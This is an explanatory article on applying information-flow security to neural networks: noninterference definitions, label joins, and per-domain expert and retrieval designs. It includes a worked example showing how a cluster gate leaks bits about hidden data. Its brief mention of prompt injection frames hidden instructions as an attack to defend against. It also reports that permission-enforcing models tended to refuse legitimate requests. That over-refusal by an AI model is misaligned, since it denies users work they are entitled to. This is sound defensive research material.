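# Enforcing What a Neural Network's Outputs May Depend On with Information-Flow Methods

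## Background: noninterference, taint tracking and declassification

Information-flow security deals with what happens to information after a program has read it. Access control, the more familiar kind of protection, determines who may open a file, but not what a permitted program then does with the contents, such as copying part of them into a log or an email. In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of research, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) note that protecting a secret by access control alone would mean granting access only to programs that never leak it, and access control cannot identify those programs. Information-flow methods instead restrict the whole path from input to output, requiring that a given input not affect a given output, whatever the program does in between.

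Such rules protect confidentiality or integrity. Under a confidentiality rule, secret inputs must not affect what outsiders see. For example, salaries in a payroll system must not reach the public website. Under an integrity rule, untrusted inputs must not affect what people rely on, so a stranger's email must not set the account number on an outgoing payment. Largely the same methods enforce both kinds of rule.

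People now want both kinds of rule for neural networks. A hospital group may train one model on records from several clinics and want its answers to one clinic's staff not to depend on the records of other clinics' patients. Someone whose language model reads web pages wants it to use facts from the pages but not be redirected by instructions hidden in them, an attack known as prompt injection. Research on programming languages offers exact definitions of such rules and proofs that particular programs satisfy them, but whether a neural network can satisfy them depends on what each definition requires.

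### Comparing two runs

The central definition comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They model a system as a machine on which users issue commands. Commands change the machine's state, and each user sees an output that depends on the state. A group of users G does not interfere with a user u if, for every possible sequence of commands w,

output to u after w = output to u after w with all of G's commands struck out.

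So u sees what u would have seen if the members of G had never used the machine. In one of their examples, the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F do not interfere with u, and F did not exist at the start. Then u will always be told that F does not exist, no matter what other people have done with it.

Later work on programs mostly varies the forbidden input where Goguen and Meseguer delete it. Let a program P take a public input l and a secret input h, and let P(l, h) stand for the part of its output that an observer sees. Noninterference then requires

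P(l, h) = P(l, h′) for every l, h and h′.

If the secret input h changes and the other input l stays fixed, the visible result P(l, h) must not change. For integrity, h is the untrusted input and P(l, h) is the result that must stay trustworthy. Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification* that definitions based on events hide whether a secret event happened at all, while definitions based on data hide only the secret's value.

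Both versions compare two runs because a single run cannot show whether the output depends on the secret. Suppose a program receives the public number 2 and the secret number 5, and prints 7. It may have added them, or it may print 7 every time. Telling these apart requires a run with a different secret. If the output changes, noninterference is false, but if it stays the same, the result covers only that pair of secrets. Proving noninterference requires an argument about all pairs, which has to come from how the program is built. Meyers (2019), in the lecture notes *Secure Typed Languages*, counts one run for checking correctness and two for noninterference.

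The definition also depends on what the observer can see. *Secure Architecture Principles*, a set of course slides, contains a password checker that compares the stored password with the guess one character at a time and returns "no" at the first mismatch. An attacker who sees only the returned value learns whether the guess was right, but one who can also time the check learns how many leading characters were right and can use this to find the password piece by piece. Sabelfeld and Myers list other such channels, including power consumption, exhausted memory, and whether the program ever finishes.

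Randomness needs care for a similar reason. Meyers considers a program whose secret is a number up to 100. The program outputs either the secret or a random number from the same range. The random branch could produce any number in that range, so a definition that compares only the sets of possible outputs accepts the program. But someone who runs it many times will notice that one number, the secret, appears more often than the others. Language models usually pick their words by a weighted random draw, so a fair comparison must either include the probabilities of outputs or use the same random draws in both runs.

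Goguen and Meseguer deliberately exclude inference of forbidden information from permitted information when they define noninterference. For example, if a public calendar shows weekly appointments at a cancer clinic, a reader can infer the diagnosis even if the system satisfies noninterference with respect to the medical file.

### Labels and joins

One can enforce such a rule without comparing every pair of runs by attaching a label to each piece of data and working out labels for whatever a program computes. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) supplied the mathematical model for this, which consists of a set of labels, a relation that fixes which label may flow into which, and a join operation that gives the label of a combination.

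In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and each label is a set of these record types. Data labelled {medical} may flow into an object labelled {medical, financial}, because anyone cleared for {medical, financial} is also cleared for {medical}, but it may not flow into an object labelled {financial}. The join of two labels is their union, so a table of diagnoses and incomes is labelled {medical, financial}. In general, the join of A and B, written A ⊕ B, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A finite set of labels forms a lattice if it has a lowest label and every two labels have a join.

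The working rule is short. If a program computes f(a₁, …, aₙ), the result gets the label

label(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ)

whatever the function f may be. Denning has a neat argument for being this strict. If the system allowed a + b to flow somewhere that a itself may not go, one could set b to zero and send a through the addition.

The rule ignores f, so anyone can apply it without understanding f. But it also marks dependences that do not exist. For example, zero times a salary is always zero, yet the result still gets the salary's label. In program analysis, such a rule is called sound (it misses no influence through the computed values) but imprecise (it reports influence where there is none).

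Trust labels work like secrecy labels with the order reversed, so mixing trusted data with untrusted data yields untrusted data. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic combine both kinds in one lattice by giving each item a pair of labels. Public, trusted data is at the bottom and may go anywhere, while secret, untrusted data at the top is the most restricted.

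### Explicit and implicit flows

Taint tracking is a simple way of using labels while a program runs. The tracker marks data from a chosen source and passes the mark to whatever the program computes from it. For the assignment

`y = secret`

this works. The value moves directly into `y`, an explicit flow, and the mark moves with it. Now let the secret be a single bit and write

`if secret then y = 1 else y = 0`

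At the end, `y` equals the secret again, but the program assigned it only the constants 1 and 0, which carry no mark. The secret affected `y` by determining which branch ran. This is an implicit flow, and a tracker that follows only data reports `y` as clean. *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships*, by Hough and Bell, reports that some real systems have this limitation. It adds that earlier attempts to follow control flow as well led to over-tainting, where so many values were marked that the tool lost much of its precision.

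An obvious repair is to mark the branch. While the program is inside an `if` that tests a secret, everything it assigns gets the secret's label. Denning shows that this still fails, using a three-line program by J. S. Fenton, an early researcher on the problem. Here `a` is the secret:

```
b = false; c = false
if not a then c = true
if not c then b = true
```

| Secret `a` | `c` after the second line | `b` after the third line |
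|---|---|---|
| true | false, unmarked | true, unmarked |
| false | true, marked | false, unmarked |

In both cases `b` ends up equal to `a`, with no mark on it. When `a` is true, the information comes from the program not assigning to `c`, so a tracker has no operation to which it could attach a mark. This is a sharper form of the earlier problem with single runs, because even knowing every step the program took is not enough without considering the branch it did not take.

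One way around this is to leave the mark on for the rest of the run once a secret has decided any branch. Labels then only rise, and Sabelfeld and Myers describe this "label creep" as the reason purely run-time labelling proved too restrictive for general use. Another way is to analyse the program text in advance, when both branches are visible. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, by Denning and Denning, describes a check that fits into a compiler and can prove that supposedly public results do not depend on confidential input. Such a check can drop the mark after the `if` statement ends, because the program reaches the next line either way. But it also rejects some safe programs. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example `if h > h then l = 0`, which typical checkers reject even though no number is greater than itself and so the assignment can never run.

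### Releasing information on purpose

Strict noninterference forbids programs that everyone needs. A login screen, for example, has to show whether the password was right, and even a rejection rules out one candidate. Declassification is the deliberate release, under a rule, of information that noninterference would block. A rule written for one purpose may release more than its designer intended. Sabelfeld and Sands classify these rules by what they release, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

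The "what" of declassification can be defined by extending the two-run comparison. Suppose a policy lets a program release only whether a secret number is odd or even. The program obeys the policy if any two secrets of the same parity give the same visible output. Similarly, if a policy permits releasing only the average of a list of salaries, any two lists with the same average must give the same visible output. This condition is plain noninterference if the policy treats all secrets as equivalent, and it allows the program to release anything if the policy treats no two secrets as equivalent.

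Limits on what may be released can fail if they don't also restrict who controls the release. Sabelfeld and Sands imagine a shop that may log at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. An attacker who can choose which digits are logged can pick different ones each time and collect the whole number without breaking the limit. Some systems therefore name an owner in each label and let only that owner release the data.

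Rules about place restrict release to marked points in the code or to a fixed route between labels. For example, secret data may have to pass through a declassifier before it can become public. Rules about time tie release to an event, as when a seller hands over a software key once payment has arrived. Other rules about time guarantee only that no attacker has enough computing power to extract the secret in a feasible amount of time.

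Sabelfeld and Sands construct a naive declassification rule under which a program counts as secure if any two runs either look the same to outsiders or include a declassification somewhere. The rule passes several reasonable tests for such rules, but it lets a program declassify one harmless bit and then leak everything else, because runs that include a declassification don't have to look the same.

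Endorsement is the counterpart of declassification for trust. A program deliberately treats untrusted data as trusted, usually after some check. Meyers gives the example of the game Battleship, where a player's move is untrusted because it comes from an opponent. Once the program has confirmed that the move is legal, the other player must accept it under the rules. A more everyday example is verifying a file's digital signature before using the file.

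Declassification and trust meet in a property called robust declassification. Myers and colleagues illustrate it with a program of one line, which copies a secret `z` into a public variable `y` if the public variable `x` is true:

`if x then y = declassify(z)`

An attacker who can set `x` decides whether the release happens, and one who can alter `z`, perhaps by getting another secret copied into it, decides what is released. If attackers can do neither, the declassification is robust, and an attacker who interferes with the system learns no more than one who only watches. Robustness matters even for the password checker, which seems to reveal very little. An attacker who can overwrite the stored password with a different secret can use the checker to test guesses about that secret.

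Robustness compares four runs, pairing each of two possible secrets, s and s′, with each of two possible attacks, a and a′. If the attacker cannot distinguish the secrets under a, it must not be able to distinguish them under a′ either. The attacks must be fair, which rules out reading the secret directly. Many useful systems fail this test because some untrusted input legitimately affects what they release, and Myers and colleagues offer a weaker version that allows endorsed data to affect the release. Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich (2026), in *The Duality of Information Flow*, recover robust release inside a type system that keeps noninterference at full strength. Robustness becomes an ordinary two-run property in their system, and they checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

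### Two routes to a network's output

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. It turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The intermediate results are called activations. The network computes new activations for each input but uses the same weights.

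Training sets the weights. They start out random. For each example, or small batch of examples, the training program computes a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output was from the wanted one, and then the gradient g, which lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It then takes a step

new weights = old weights − η · g

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. In an ordinary network one example can move nearly every weight a little. The next gradient depends on the weights as they now stand, so an early example also leaves a trace in every later step.

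A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of activations for each token position. Information passes between positions by attention. For position i, the network computes a score sᵢⱼ for each position j that i may draw on (in a model that generates text, itself and the earlier ones). It turns the scores into shares,

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ),

and adds up the positions' contributions in those proportions, Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where vⱼ is a list of numbers computed from position j. The exponential function is never zero. So in exact arithmetic every position within reach gets some share, however small, unless someone deliberately blocks it. After the last layer the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, the program draws one, appends it to the text, and starts over.

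Data can therefore reach an output by two routes. Training data acts through the weights and shapes the answer to every prompt from every user for as long as those weights are in use. Prompt text acts through the activations and shapes only the answers the model generates with that text in its context, although the influence spreads to each new token, which then becomes input for later tokens.

The two-run comparison works for both prompt text and training data, but it takes far more computation for training data. For prompt text, one runs the same weights twice, changing the forbidden passage between runs, which usually takes seconds. For training data, one trains the model twice in full, on data sets that differ only in the forbidden part.

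Some routes are also easier to cut than others. Token positions are separate when they enter the network, and each attention link from one to another is a term in a sum that a programmer can remove. Influence through the weights is harder to remove because, after ordinary training, no separate part of the network corresponds to a single example. Anyone who wants to be able to remove an example's effect exactly should plan for it before training begins.

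### Why joining every label is sound and nearly useless

Denning's rule covers any function of any number of inputs, so it covers neural networks as they are, without any insight into what the weights mean. Each gradient step joins the label of the example to the label of the weights. By the end of training, the weights have the join of the labels of all the training data. The output then gets

label(output) = label(weights) ⊕ label(token 1) ⊕ … ⊕ label(token n).

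This is sound. Inside the network, it also avoids much of the difficulty that Fenton's program creates, because a network's layers consist mostly of multiplication and addition, which create explicit flows that an ordinary tracker can follow. Implicit flows return when a computed value determines, for instance, which part of a network runs or whether a surrounding program sends an email.

The rule can restrict outputs more than necessary. If the hospital group's model learned from clinics A, B and C, every answer has the label {A, B, C}, and a nurse cleared only for A may not read any of them, even one that names the capital of France. If a prompt includes one untrusted web page, the whole answer is untrusted, and a strict system may not use any part of it to fill in a payment. In an agent, a program that feeds a model's outputs back to it as inputs, labels become gradually more restrictive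 from step to step.

Strictly applied, the integrity rule makes a large language model's weights untrusted before the model receives any prompt, because developers train it on large amounts of text from the open web, which anyone can write. A designer who labels only the prompt has in effect endorsed the weights. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from several companies and universities, instead treats the model as an untrusted component and calls for a separate, trusted mechanism to check its actions. Consistent with Denning's rule for labels, the paper argues that information-flow control depends on keeping flows separate, that language models mix all their inputs, and that disentangling those inputs inside a model remains a research problem.

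One can also avoid the question by keeping forbidden data out of the network. Gouni and colleagues give an example in which a function called `neural_net` has a type that forbids its use in any computation that depends on untrusted data. The compiler accepts a call on a stored password and marks the result as secret, but it rejects a call on text typed by a user. This gives a guarantee for the program around the network, but it rules out nearly all the uses that make language models attractive, because they involve reading text from elsewhere.

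The joined label is often correct for an ordinary network, even if most inputs contribute almost nothing to a given answer. Noninterference requires the visible output to stay the same when the forbidden input changes, and a contribution of one part in a million can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens is sampled. To justify a narrower label, a designer has to build the network so that the forbidden input has no path to the output, for example by computing the answer only with weights that no gradient from the forbidden data has changed.

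## One expert module per security domain

One way to keep forbidden data from influencing the output is to train separate weights on each part of the training data and activate only the weights that the current user may draw on. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues developed this approach for language models in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023), presented at USENIX Security 2024. In one of their examples, a company wants to train a code-completion model on its internal repositories, but each engineer may read only some of them. A model trained on all the repositories may reveal restricted code, while one trained only on those everyone may read gives worse suggestions. Training a separate model for each set of permissions would avoid both problems, but 50 repositories allow 2⁵⁰ such sets, more than a quadrillion.

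### Noninterference for training data

Tiwari and colleagues divide the training data D into security domains d₁, …, dₘ, each with a single access rule. A user's access policy a is the set of domains that this user may draw on. Let M_D(a, x) stand for the model's response to prompt x under policy a after training on D, where the response is the whole probability distribution over possible outputs. The model satisfies noninterference for policy a if, for every prompt x and every two training sets D and D′,

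if dⱼ = d′ⱼ for every j in a, then M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x).

This means that if clinic C replaced all its records and the hospital group retrained the model, a nurse cleared only for clinic A would get the same answers with the same probabilities. The definition also covers when the model stops generating, so the length of an answer cannot reveal information the nurse isn't cleared to see. It does not cover how long the answer takes to arrive.

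The policy a is the same in both runs, so it must come from something trusted outside the model, such as the company's login system. The definition also treats training as a fixed function of the data, although real training starts from random weights. An engineer who wants the equation to hold exactly should give each domain its own random seed. If all the domains drew in turn from a single stream of random numbers, a larger d₂ would use up more of it and change the starting weights for d₃.

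### Adapters, a gate and a weighted average

The design starts with a model trained on public data, whose weights are then frozen. For each security domain, Tiwari and colleagues add small blocks of new weights, called adapters, to every layer and train them only on that domain's data. Together, a domain's adapters form its expert, eⱼ = train(dⱼ). The team also tried larger experts, up to a fully retrained copy of the model, but the adapters were at most 0.1% worse on the five largest domains of their Reddit data.

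Freezing the shared weights is essential. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, had already built a language model with one expert per domain, but they trained its attention layers and token embeddings on all the domains together. They measured the effect of removing an expert using perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well (a perplexity of 20 is as bad as guessing among 20 equally likely tokens). On text from the removed domain, average perplexity rose from 18.2 to 28.5. Models retrained without the domain scored 30.6, so removing the expert had nearly the same effect as never training on the domain. But they state that removal does not guarantee complete forgetting, because the shared weights were also trained on the domain. Perplexity could not have established such a guarantee anyway, since a model can predict a text badly and still depend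 on it.

With separate experts in place, the system has to decide which to use. Running all the accessible ones is slow, and it also lowers accuracy because irrelevant experts dilute the useful ones. A gate therefore picks the k most relevant, three by default. Tiwari and colleagues offer three gates:

- The known-domain gate relies on the user to name the domain closest to the task, such as the current project. It looks up how well each accessible expert predicted held-out text from that domain, and it refuses the request if the user has no access to the named domain.
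- The pairwise gate uses BERT, an older public language model, to turn a sample of the user's text into a list of 768 numbers, called a vector. It compares this with a vector computed in advance for each accessible domain and chooses the domains whose vectors point in the most similar direction.
- The cluster gate is meant for very large numbers of domains. It sorts the domain vectors into groups in advance and then searches only the group nearest to the user's text.

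The pairwise gate gives larger domains a bonus because their experts have had more training. The bonus depends on the domain's share of the training examples, which Tiwari and colleagues calculate among accessible domains only. If they had divided by the total for all domains, the size of a hidden domain would have changed the bonuses and sometimes the gate's choice.

The last step combines the chosen experts' predictions. The method comes from DEMix and uses Bayes' rule, starting from the assumption that all k experts are equally suitable. An expert gets more weight if it assigned a higher probability to the text so far:

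wⱼ = P(text so far | expert j) / Σᵢ P(text so far | expert i)

P(next token) = Σⱼ wⱼ · P(next token | expert j)

Both sums cover only the k chosen experts. Suppose k is 2, and the two experts assigned the text so far probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001. Their weights are then 0.8 and 0.2. If the first assigns the next token a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.1, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. This calculation needs no training and uses no inaccessible experts.

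### Why a learned router leaks

Networks with several experts usually choose among them with a trained router. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the router is a matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying each row by the current activations gives a score for that expert. Training adjusts the rows and the experts together, on all the data.

Suppose a user may draw on domains A and B but not on C. Each training example from C can change all three rows of the router, and with them the balance between A and B. Deleting C's expert and its row before the user's request doesn't undo this. If the router now gives the experts for A and B weights of 70% and 30% on some prompt, it might have given them 60% and 40% had the data in C been different. The user's answer then depends on C, even though neither of the experts that produced it was trained on C's data.

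This is an implicit flow because the forbidden data affect only how the router chooses and weights the experts. Tiwari and colleagues therefore rule out any gate or averaging rule learned from the whole training set.

The same reasoning limits a side benefit they mention, that the design helps to trace an answer to its sources because only the few activated experts influence it. The gate also compared the other accessible domains, and a change in one of those could have led it to choose different experts. Strictly, the answer's label therefore has to include every domain that the gate considered.

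Some recent systems train the gate anyway. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) puts a secret key token at the start of an authorised user's prompt. A trained gate reads that position and, if the key is valid, selects an adapter trained on the raw private data. Otherwise it selects a protective adapter, for example one trained on the same data with names and addresses masked. In the paper's tests, the gate selected the right adapter every time, and leaks of personal data fell substantially. But even perfect selection would not give noninterference with an adapter trained on masked records, because those records are derived from the private ones. Editing the unmasked part of a record changes what the protective adapter learns, and so may change what users without a key see.

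### Accuracy and cost

Tiwari and colleagues tested their design on two collections of public text that stood in for restricted data. The first was a year of comments from 50 subreddits (topic forums on Reddit), with GPT-2 as the base model. The second was 79 code repositories in five programming languages, with Meta's OPT as the base model. Each subreddit or repository was a security domain. For each collection, they drew several hundred random access policies, which granted access to anywhere from one domain to all of them, and compared the design's perplexity with the base model's.

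| Training and access | Perplexity reduction, Reddit | Perplexity reduction, code |
|---|---|---|
| Separate experts, all domains accessible | 38% | 44–62%, depending on language |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all domains together | 48% | about 75% |

The difference between the rows is the performance lost by keeping the domains apart, even for a user with access to all of them. The reduction is smaller for users with less access. It averaged 11.5% with a single accessible subreddit, mostly because one random subreddit is rarely very relevant to the text at hand. Models fine-tuned from scratch for particular access policies showed the same trend.

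Averaging the experts' weights into one expert takes less compute than averaging their predictions, because the system runs only once per token. On Reddit, averaging weights achieved a reduction of at most 29%, compared with 38% for averaging predictions.

In a test with 10,000 domains, the design added at most 1.9% to response time and 13% to memory use. The three chosen experts ran in parallel on three graphics processors, so total computation roughly triples, and the memory figure is for each processor. In the timing test, the gate chose experts from a sample of only 100 tokens, whereas the default in the accuracy tests was 10,000. Many subreddits were recognisable from 128 tokens, but a few took about 8,000. A user who types a short question without naming a domain should therefore expect less suitable experts than the accuracy figures imply.

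None of these experiments tests noninterference. The security claim rests on the argument that no step uses inaccessible data, so a single step that does would refute the claim.

### A leak through the clusters

The cluster gate contains such a step. Before any user arrives, it sorts the vectors of all m domains into clusters. When a request comes in, it computes each cluster's centre from the accessible domains only, finds the centre nearest to the user's text, and picks the best accessible experts in that cluster. Tiwari and colleagues recompute the centres for each user so that inaccessible domains can't affect which cluster is nearest. But the clusters themselves still depend on every domain, including the inaccessible ones.

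Four domains are enough to show the effect. For simplicity, each vector is an arrow in a plane, described by its angle. Domain A points to 0°, B to 40° and C to 90°. These three are the same size, and the user may access them but not D. The user's text points to 60°. The gate forms two clusters and picks one expert. The example compares two versions of D, one pointing to 100° and one to −30°.

| Hidden domain D | Clusters formed in advance | Centres from accessible domains | Centre nearest to 60° | Expert chosen |
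|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100° | {A, B} and {C, D} | 20° and 90° | 90° | C |
| −30° | {A, D} and {B, C} | 0° and 65° | 65° | B |

In the first row, D is close to C and clusters with it, which leaves B with A. The centre of C and D's cluster, at 90°, is 30° from the text, while the centre of A and B's, at 20°, is 40° away, so the gate searches only the cluster that contains C and D. In the second row, D clusters with A, so B and C share a cluster, and the gate selects B because it is only 20° from the text. The accessible data, the policy and the prompt are the same in both rows. Unless B and C make the same predictions, the user gets a different output distribution, which violates the definition.

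The leak is narrow because hidden domains can affect the output only through how the accessible ones are grouped. There are four ways to sort three domains into at most two groups, so in this example an attacker could learn at most two bits about D, however many questions they asked. With 49 accessible domains and ten clusters, the limit is about 140 bits, and real data would probably allow far fewer. That is too little to reproduce a document, but it could reveal that a hidden project resembles one the attacker knows. The cluster gate also fails to provide the zero leakage promised in the paper.

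The easiest repair is to use the pairwise gate, which would choose B in both rows. It was also more accurate than the cluster gate in the tests, by 3% on Reddit and 9% on Python code. But it is slow with very many domains. It searched 10,000 domains in 0.16 seconds but took 17 seconds to search a million. The cluster gate, with a thousand clusters, searched a million in 0.15 seconds.

An operator who needs clusters can form them separately for each access policy, using only the domains in that policy. The operator can also fix reference points from public text and assign each domain to the nearest one, so that a domain's cluster depends only on its own data and public data. With reference points at 0° and 90°, for example, B always joins A, wherever D points. The gate would then choose C for the text at 60° under every version of D, although C is not the best match.

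The same mistake appears in *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024), which also trains one adapter per access group and blocks the adapters that a user may not use. It finds the most relevant adapter with a statistical model fitted to sample texts from all the groups, including a projection chosen to separate the groups as well as possible. A hidden group therefore affects how the system ranks the permitted ones. The paper's access test withheld the adapter trained on the queried domain, and perplexity rose from 2.4 to 15.2 for the language model Llama 2. This shows that much of the knowledge about a domain was in its adapter, but the test could not detect a leak through the ranking.

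Fleshman and Van Durme (2025), in *SEQR*, avoid the problem by scoring each adapter separately. They rule out training a router across protected data sets, because someone with access to the router could extract information about them. Their adapters add a product of two matrices, BᵢA, to a layer's weights. All adapters share the matrix A, which is random and never trained, while Bᵢ comes from domain i alone. For an activation vector x, the score is

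sᵢ = (‖BᵢAx‖ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where ‖BᵢAx‖ is the length of the adapter's output, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that length on the adapter's own training data. The idea is that an adapter responds most strongly to text like the text it learned from. Everything in sᵢ comes from domain i, the public model and the request, so choosing the highest score among the accessible adapters meets the definition.

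The method is also fast enough not to need clusters. Bᵢ can be factored into QᵢRᵢ, where Qᵢ preserves lengths and Rᵢ is a small square matrix, so ‖RᵢAx‖ equals ‖BᵢAx‖ but takes much less computation. In one example with 1,000 adapters, this cut routing from 66 million operations to 64,000.

### FlexOlmo

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to much larger models in *FlexOlmo*. They wanted to let organisations contribute to a shared language model without handing over their data, and to let users leave out any contribution later. They started from a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of public text. Seven further data sets, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts, stood in for closed collections with separate owners. The combined model has 37 billion parameters and uses four of its eight experts for each token.

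Each owner receives a copy of the public model and adds an expert, here a full-sized replacement for the feedforward part of every layer (the part that processes each token position separately). The owner trains only this expert and its row of the router, with the public expert and the attention layers frozen. The row starts as an average of vectors computed from the owner's documents. During training, the router weighs the new expert against the frozen public one, so experts trained separately all learn to work with the same public expert. The final model is built by stacking the router rows. Deleting an owner's expert and router row removes that owner's data.

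This router is learned, but it passes the test that an ordinary learned router fails, because each of its rows depends on only one owner's data. Shi and colleagues also describe an optional step that tunes all the rows together after the merger. The parts compare with the definition as follows.

| Part of FlexOlmo | Data that shape it | Meets the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers and public expert | Public data | Yes |
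| Expert i | Public data and dᵢ | Yes |
| Router row i, before tuning | Public data and dᵢ | Yes |
| Any router row, after tuning | Public documents selected with the help of every closed data set | No |

In the last row, the tuning step trains only on public documents, but the choice of those documents carries information about the closed data, which is another implicit flow. Each owner trains a classifier to tell the closed data from public data, then picks the public documents that look most like the closed ones. Tuning then spreads this information to every row of the router. If the news owner had different articles, the classifier could pick different public documents, and the router could weight the mathematics and code experts differently, even for a user who has excluded news. Deleting the news expert and its row afterwards would not reverse this.

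Leaving out the tuning lowered the average score over 31 tasks from 52.4 to 51.3, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. On mathematics, the untuned model scored higher than the tuned one, at 52.1 against 48.5. An operator who wants the guarantee can skip the tuning, or tune a separate router for each access policy with documents chosen only by the owners included in that policy.

Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert to test removal. The model became worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. This result fits the design but, as with DEMix, cannot establish independence.

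The FlexOlmo paper also measures how much training text can be extracted while an expert is switched on. Each model was given the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and continued each one ten times. A document counted as extracted if any continuation came very close to the original. The rate was 1.6% for a model trained only on the mathematics data and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert. The public model had never seen those documents but still had a rate of 0.1%, apparently because some openings nearly determine what follows. A close match therefore does not prove that a document influenced the model.

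Noninterference does not limit this kind of extraction, because the people doing it are allowed to use the expert. It also holds only if users can reach the model solely through a system that enforces their policy. But Shi and colleagues published FlexOlmo's weights, so anyone who downloads them can switch on every expert. For private or sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend that owners train their experts with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the weights.

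## Per-user models, retrieval and differential privacy

Expert modules confine each restricted data set to its own weights. A system can also keep restricted data out of the weights entirely by looking up permitted documents for each request. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, compared this approach with ways of training on the same documents. Their example, from Microsoft, is a writing assistant for people who edit a document together. The assistant should use whatever all the co-authors can read, without revealing a confidential project that only some of them know about.

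### What a whole group may read

Each document d has a label ℓ(d), the set of people who may read it. For a group of users U, the projection of a data set D is the part that every member may read:

D_U = {d in D : U ⊆ ℓ(d)}

Suppose three colleagues have four documents.

| Document | Readers |
|---|---|
| Salary plan | Alice |
| Merger memo | Alice, Bob |
| Budget | Bob, Charlie |
| Style guide | Alice, Bob, Charlie |

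When Alice writes alone, the assistant may use the salary plan, the merger memo and the style guide. When she writes with Bob, it may use only the memo and the guide, and once Charlie joins them, only the guide. In general, if D_U is the set of documents the assistant may use for group U, then D_{U∪V} = D_U ∩ D_V, so adding people to a group never lets the assistant use more documents.

Let f(x, D, U) be the assistant's response to prompt x for group U. Noninterference takes the same form as it did for security domains, but with single documents in their place. For every prompt, every group and every two data sets D and D′,

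if D_U = D′_U, then f(x, D, U) and f(x, D′, U) have the same probability distribution.

The group has to include everyone who will see the text. If Charlie joins after Alice and Bob have drafted three pages, those pages may draw on the merger memo, so showing them to Charlie declassifies them.

### Four ways to build the assistant

A model trained only on public text trivially satisfies the definition, because no private document can affect it. A single model fine-tuned on all the documents does not satisfy it. The label on that model's weights is the join of all the documents' labels, so only someone cleared for every document can safely use the model.

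The third option is to fine-tune a separate model for each group on that group's projection, and the fourth is to give a public model passages from the projection along with the prompt. If θ stands for the weights and g for the model's calculation, the two are

f(x, D, U) = g_θ(D_U)(x)  (one model per group)

f(x, D, U) = g_θ(x, D_U)  (retrieval)

In both formulas, D appears only as D_U, so two data sets with the same projection must give the same distribution. With a separate model for every group, the number of models grows as quickly as it does with a separate model for every set of code repositories, whereas retrieval needs one model for everybody. Retrieval also remains secure against an attacker who can inspect the weights, because the weights contain nothing private.

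Some researchers have instead tried to enforce permissions in the model itself. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested this on models that turn questions into database queries, using prompts, a separate verification step and fine-tuning. Models that leaked less across roles tended to refuse legitimate requests. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adjusted a model's activations according to the user's permissions and cut violations by up to 86.5%. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned small sets of weights on separate data collections. It measured how well access control worked, partly with attacks that try to detect whether a text was in the training data, but such measurements cannot establish noninterference.

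### Retrieval against fine-tuning

Wutschitz and colleagues tested the options on two collections of scientific articles, treating authors as users who may read whatever they wrote or co-wrote. One collection had 39,708 articles from the publisher Elsevier. The other had articles from the preprint server arXiv, all from after October 2021 because the base model, GPT-3, might have been trained on earlier ones. The task was to continue an abstract from its first 10%, 25% or 50%. For retrieval, a public encoder turned this opening and the sentences of the permitted articles into vectors, and the system put the 16 or 24 sentences closest to the opening in front of the prompt. The table gives perplexities, where lower is better.

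| Model and available articles | Elsevier, 10% given | Elsevier, 50% given | arXiv, 10% given | arXiv, 50% given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, none | 10.9 | 10.4 | 12.6 | 11.8 |
| Fine-tuned on all articles | 10.6 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 13.0 |
| Retrieval, a random other author's | 11.2 | 10.5 | 13.2 | 12.2 |
| Retrieval, the authors' other articles | 9.7 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Retrieval, all the authors' articles | 8.6 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
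| Retrieval, only the article itself | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 6.8 |

The last two rows overstate the benefit of retrieval for a writing assistant, because the system could look up the body of the article whose abstract it was predicting. Using the authors' other articles is closer to starting a new document, and it still lowered perplexity by 11% on Elsevier and 16% on arXiv when the model was given a tenth of the abstract. Irrelevant passages made predictions slightly worse than no passages.

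Fine-tuning one model per group would have taken too many resources to test in full, so Wutschitz and colleagues tested it on 50 abstracts from each collection. Given a tenth of the abstract, these models scored 8.50 on Elsevier and 10.6 on arXiv, compared with 8.42 and 8.45 for retrieval from the same articles.

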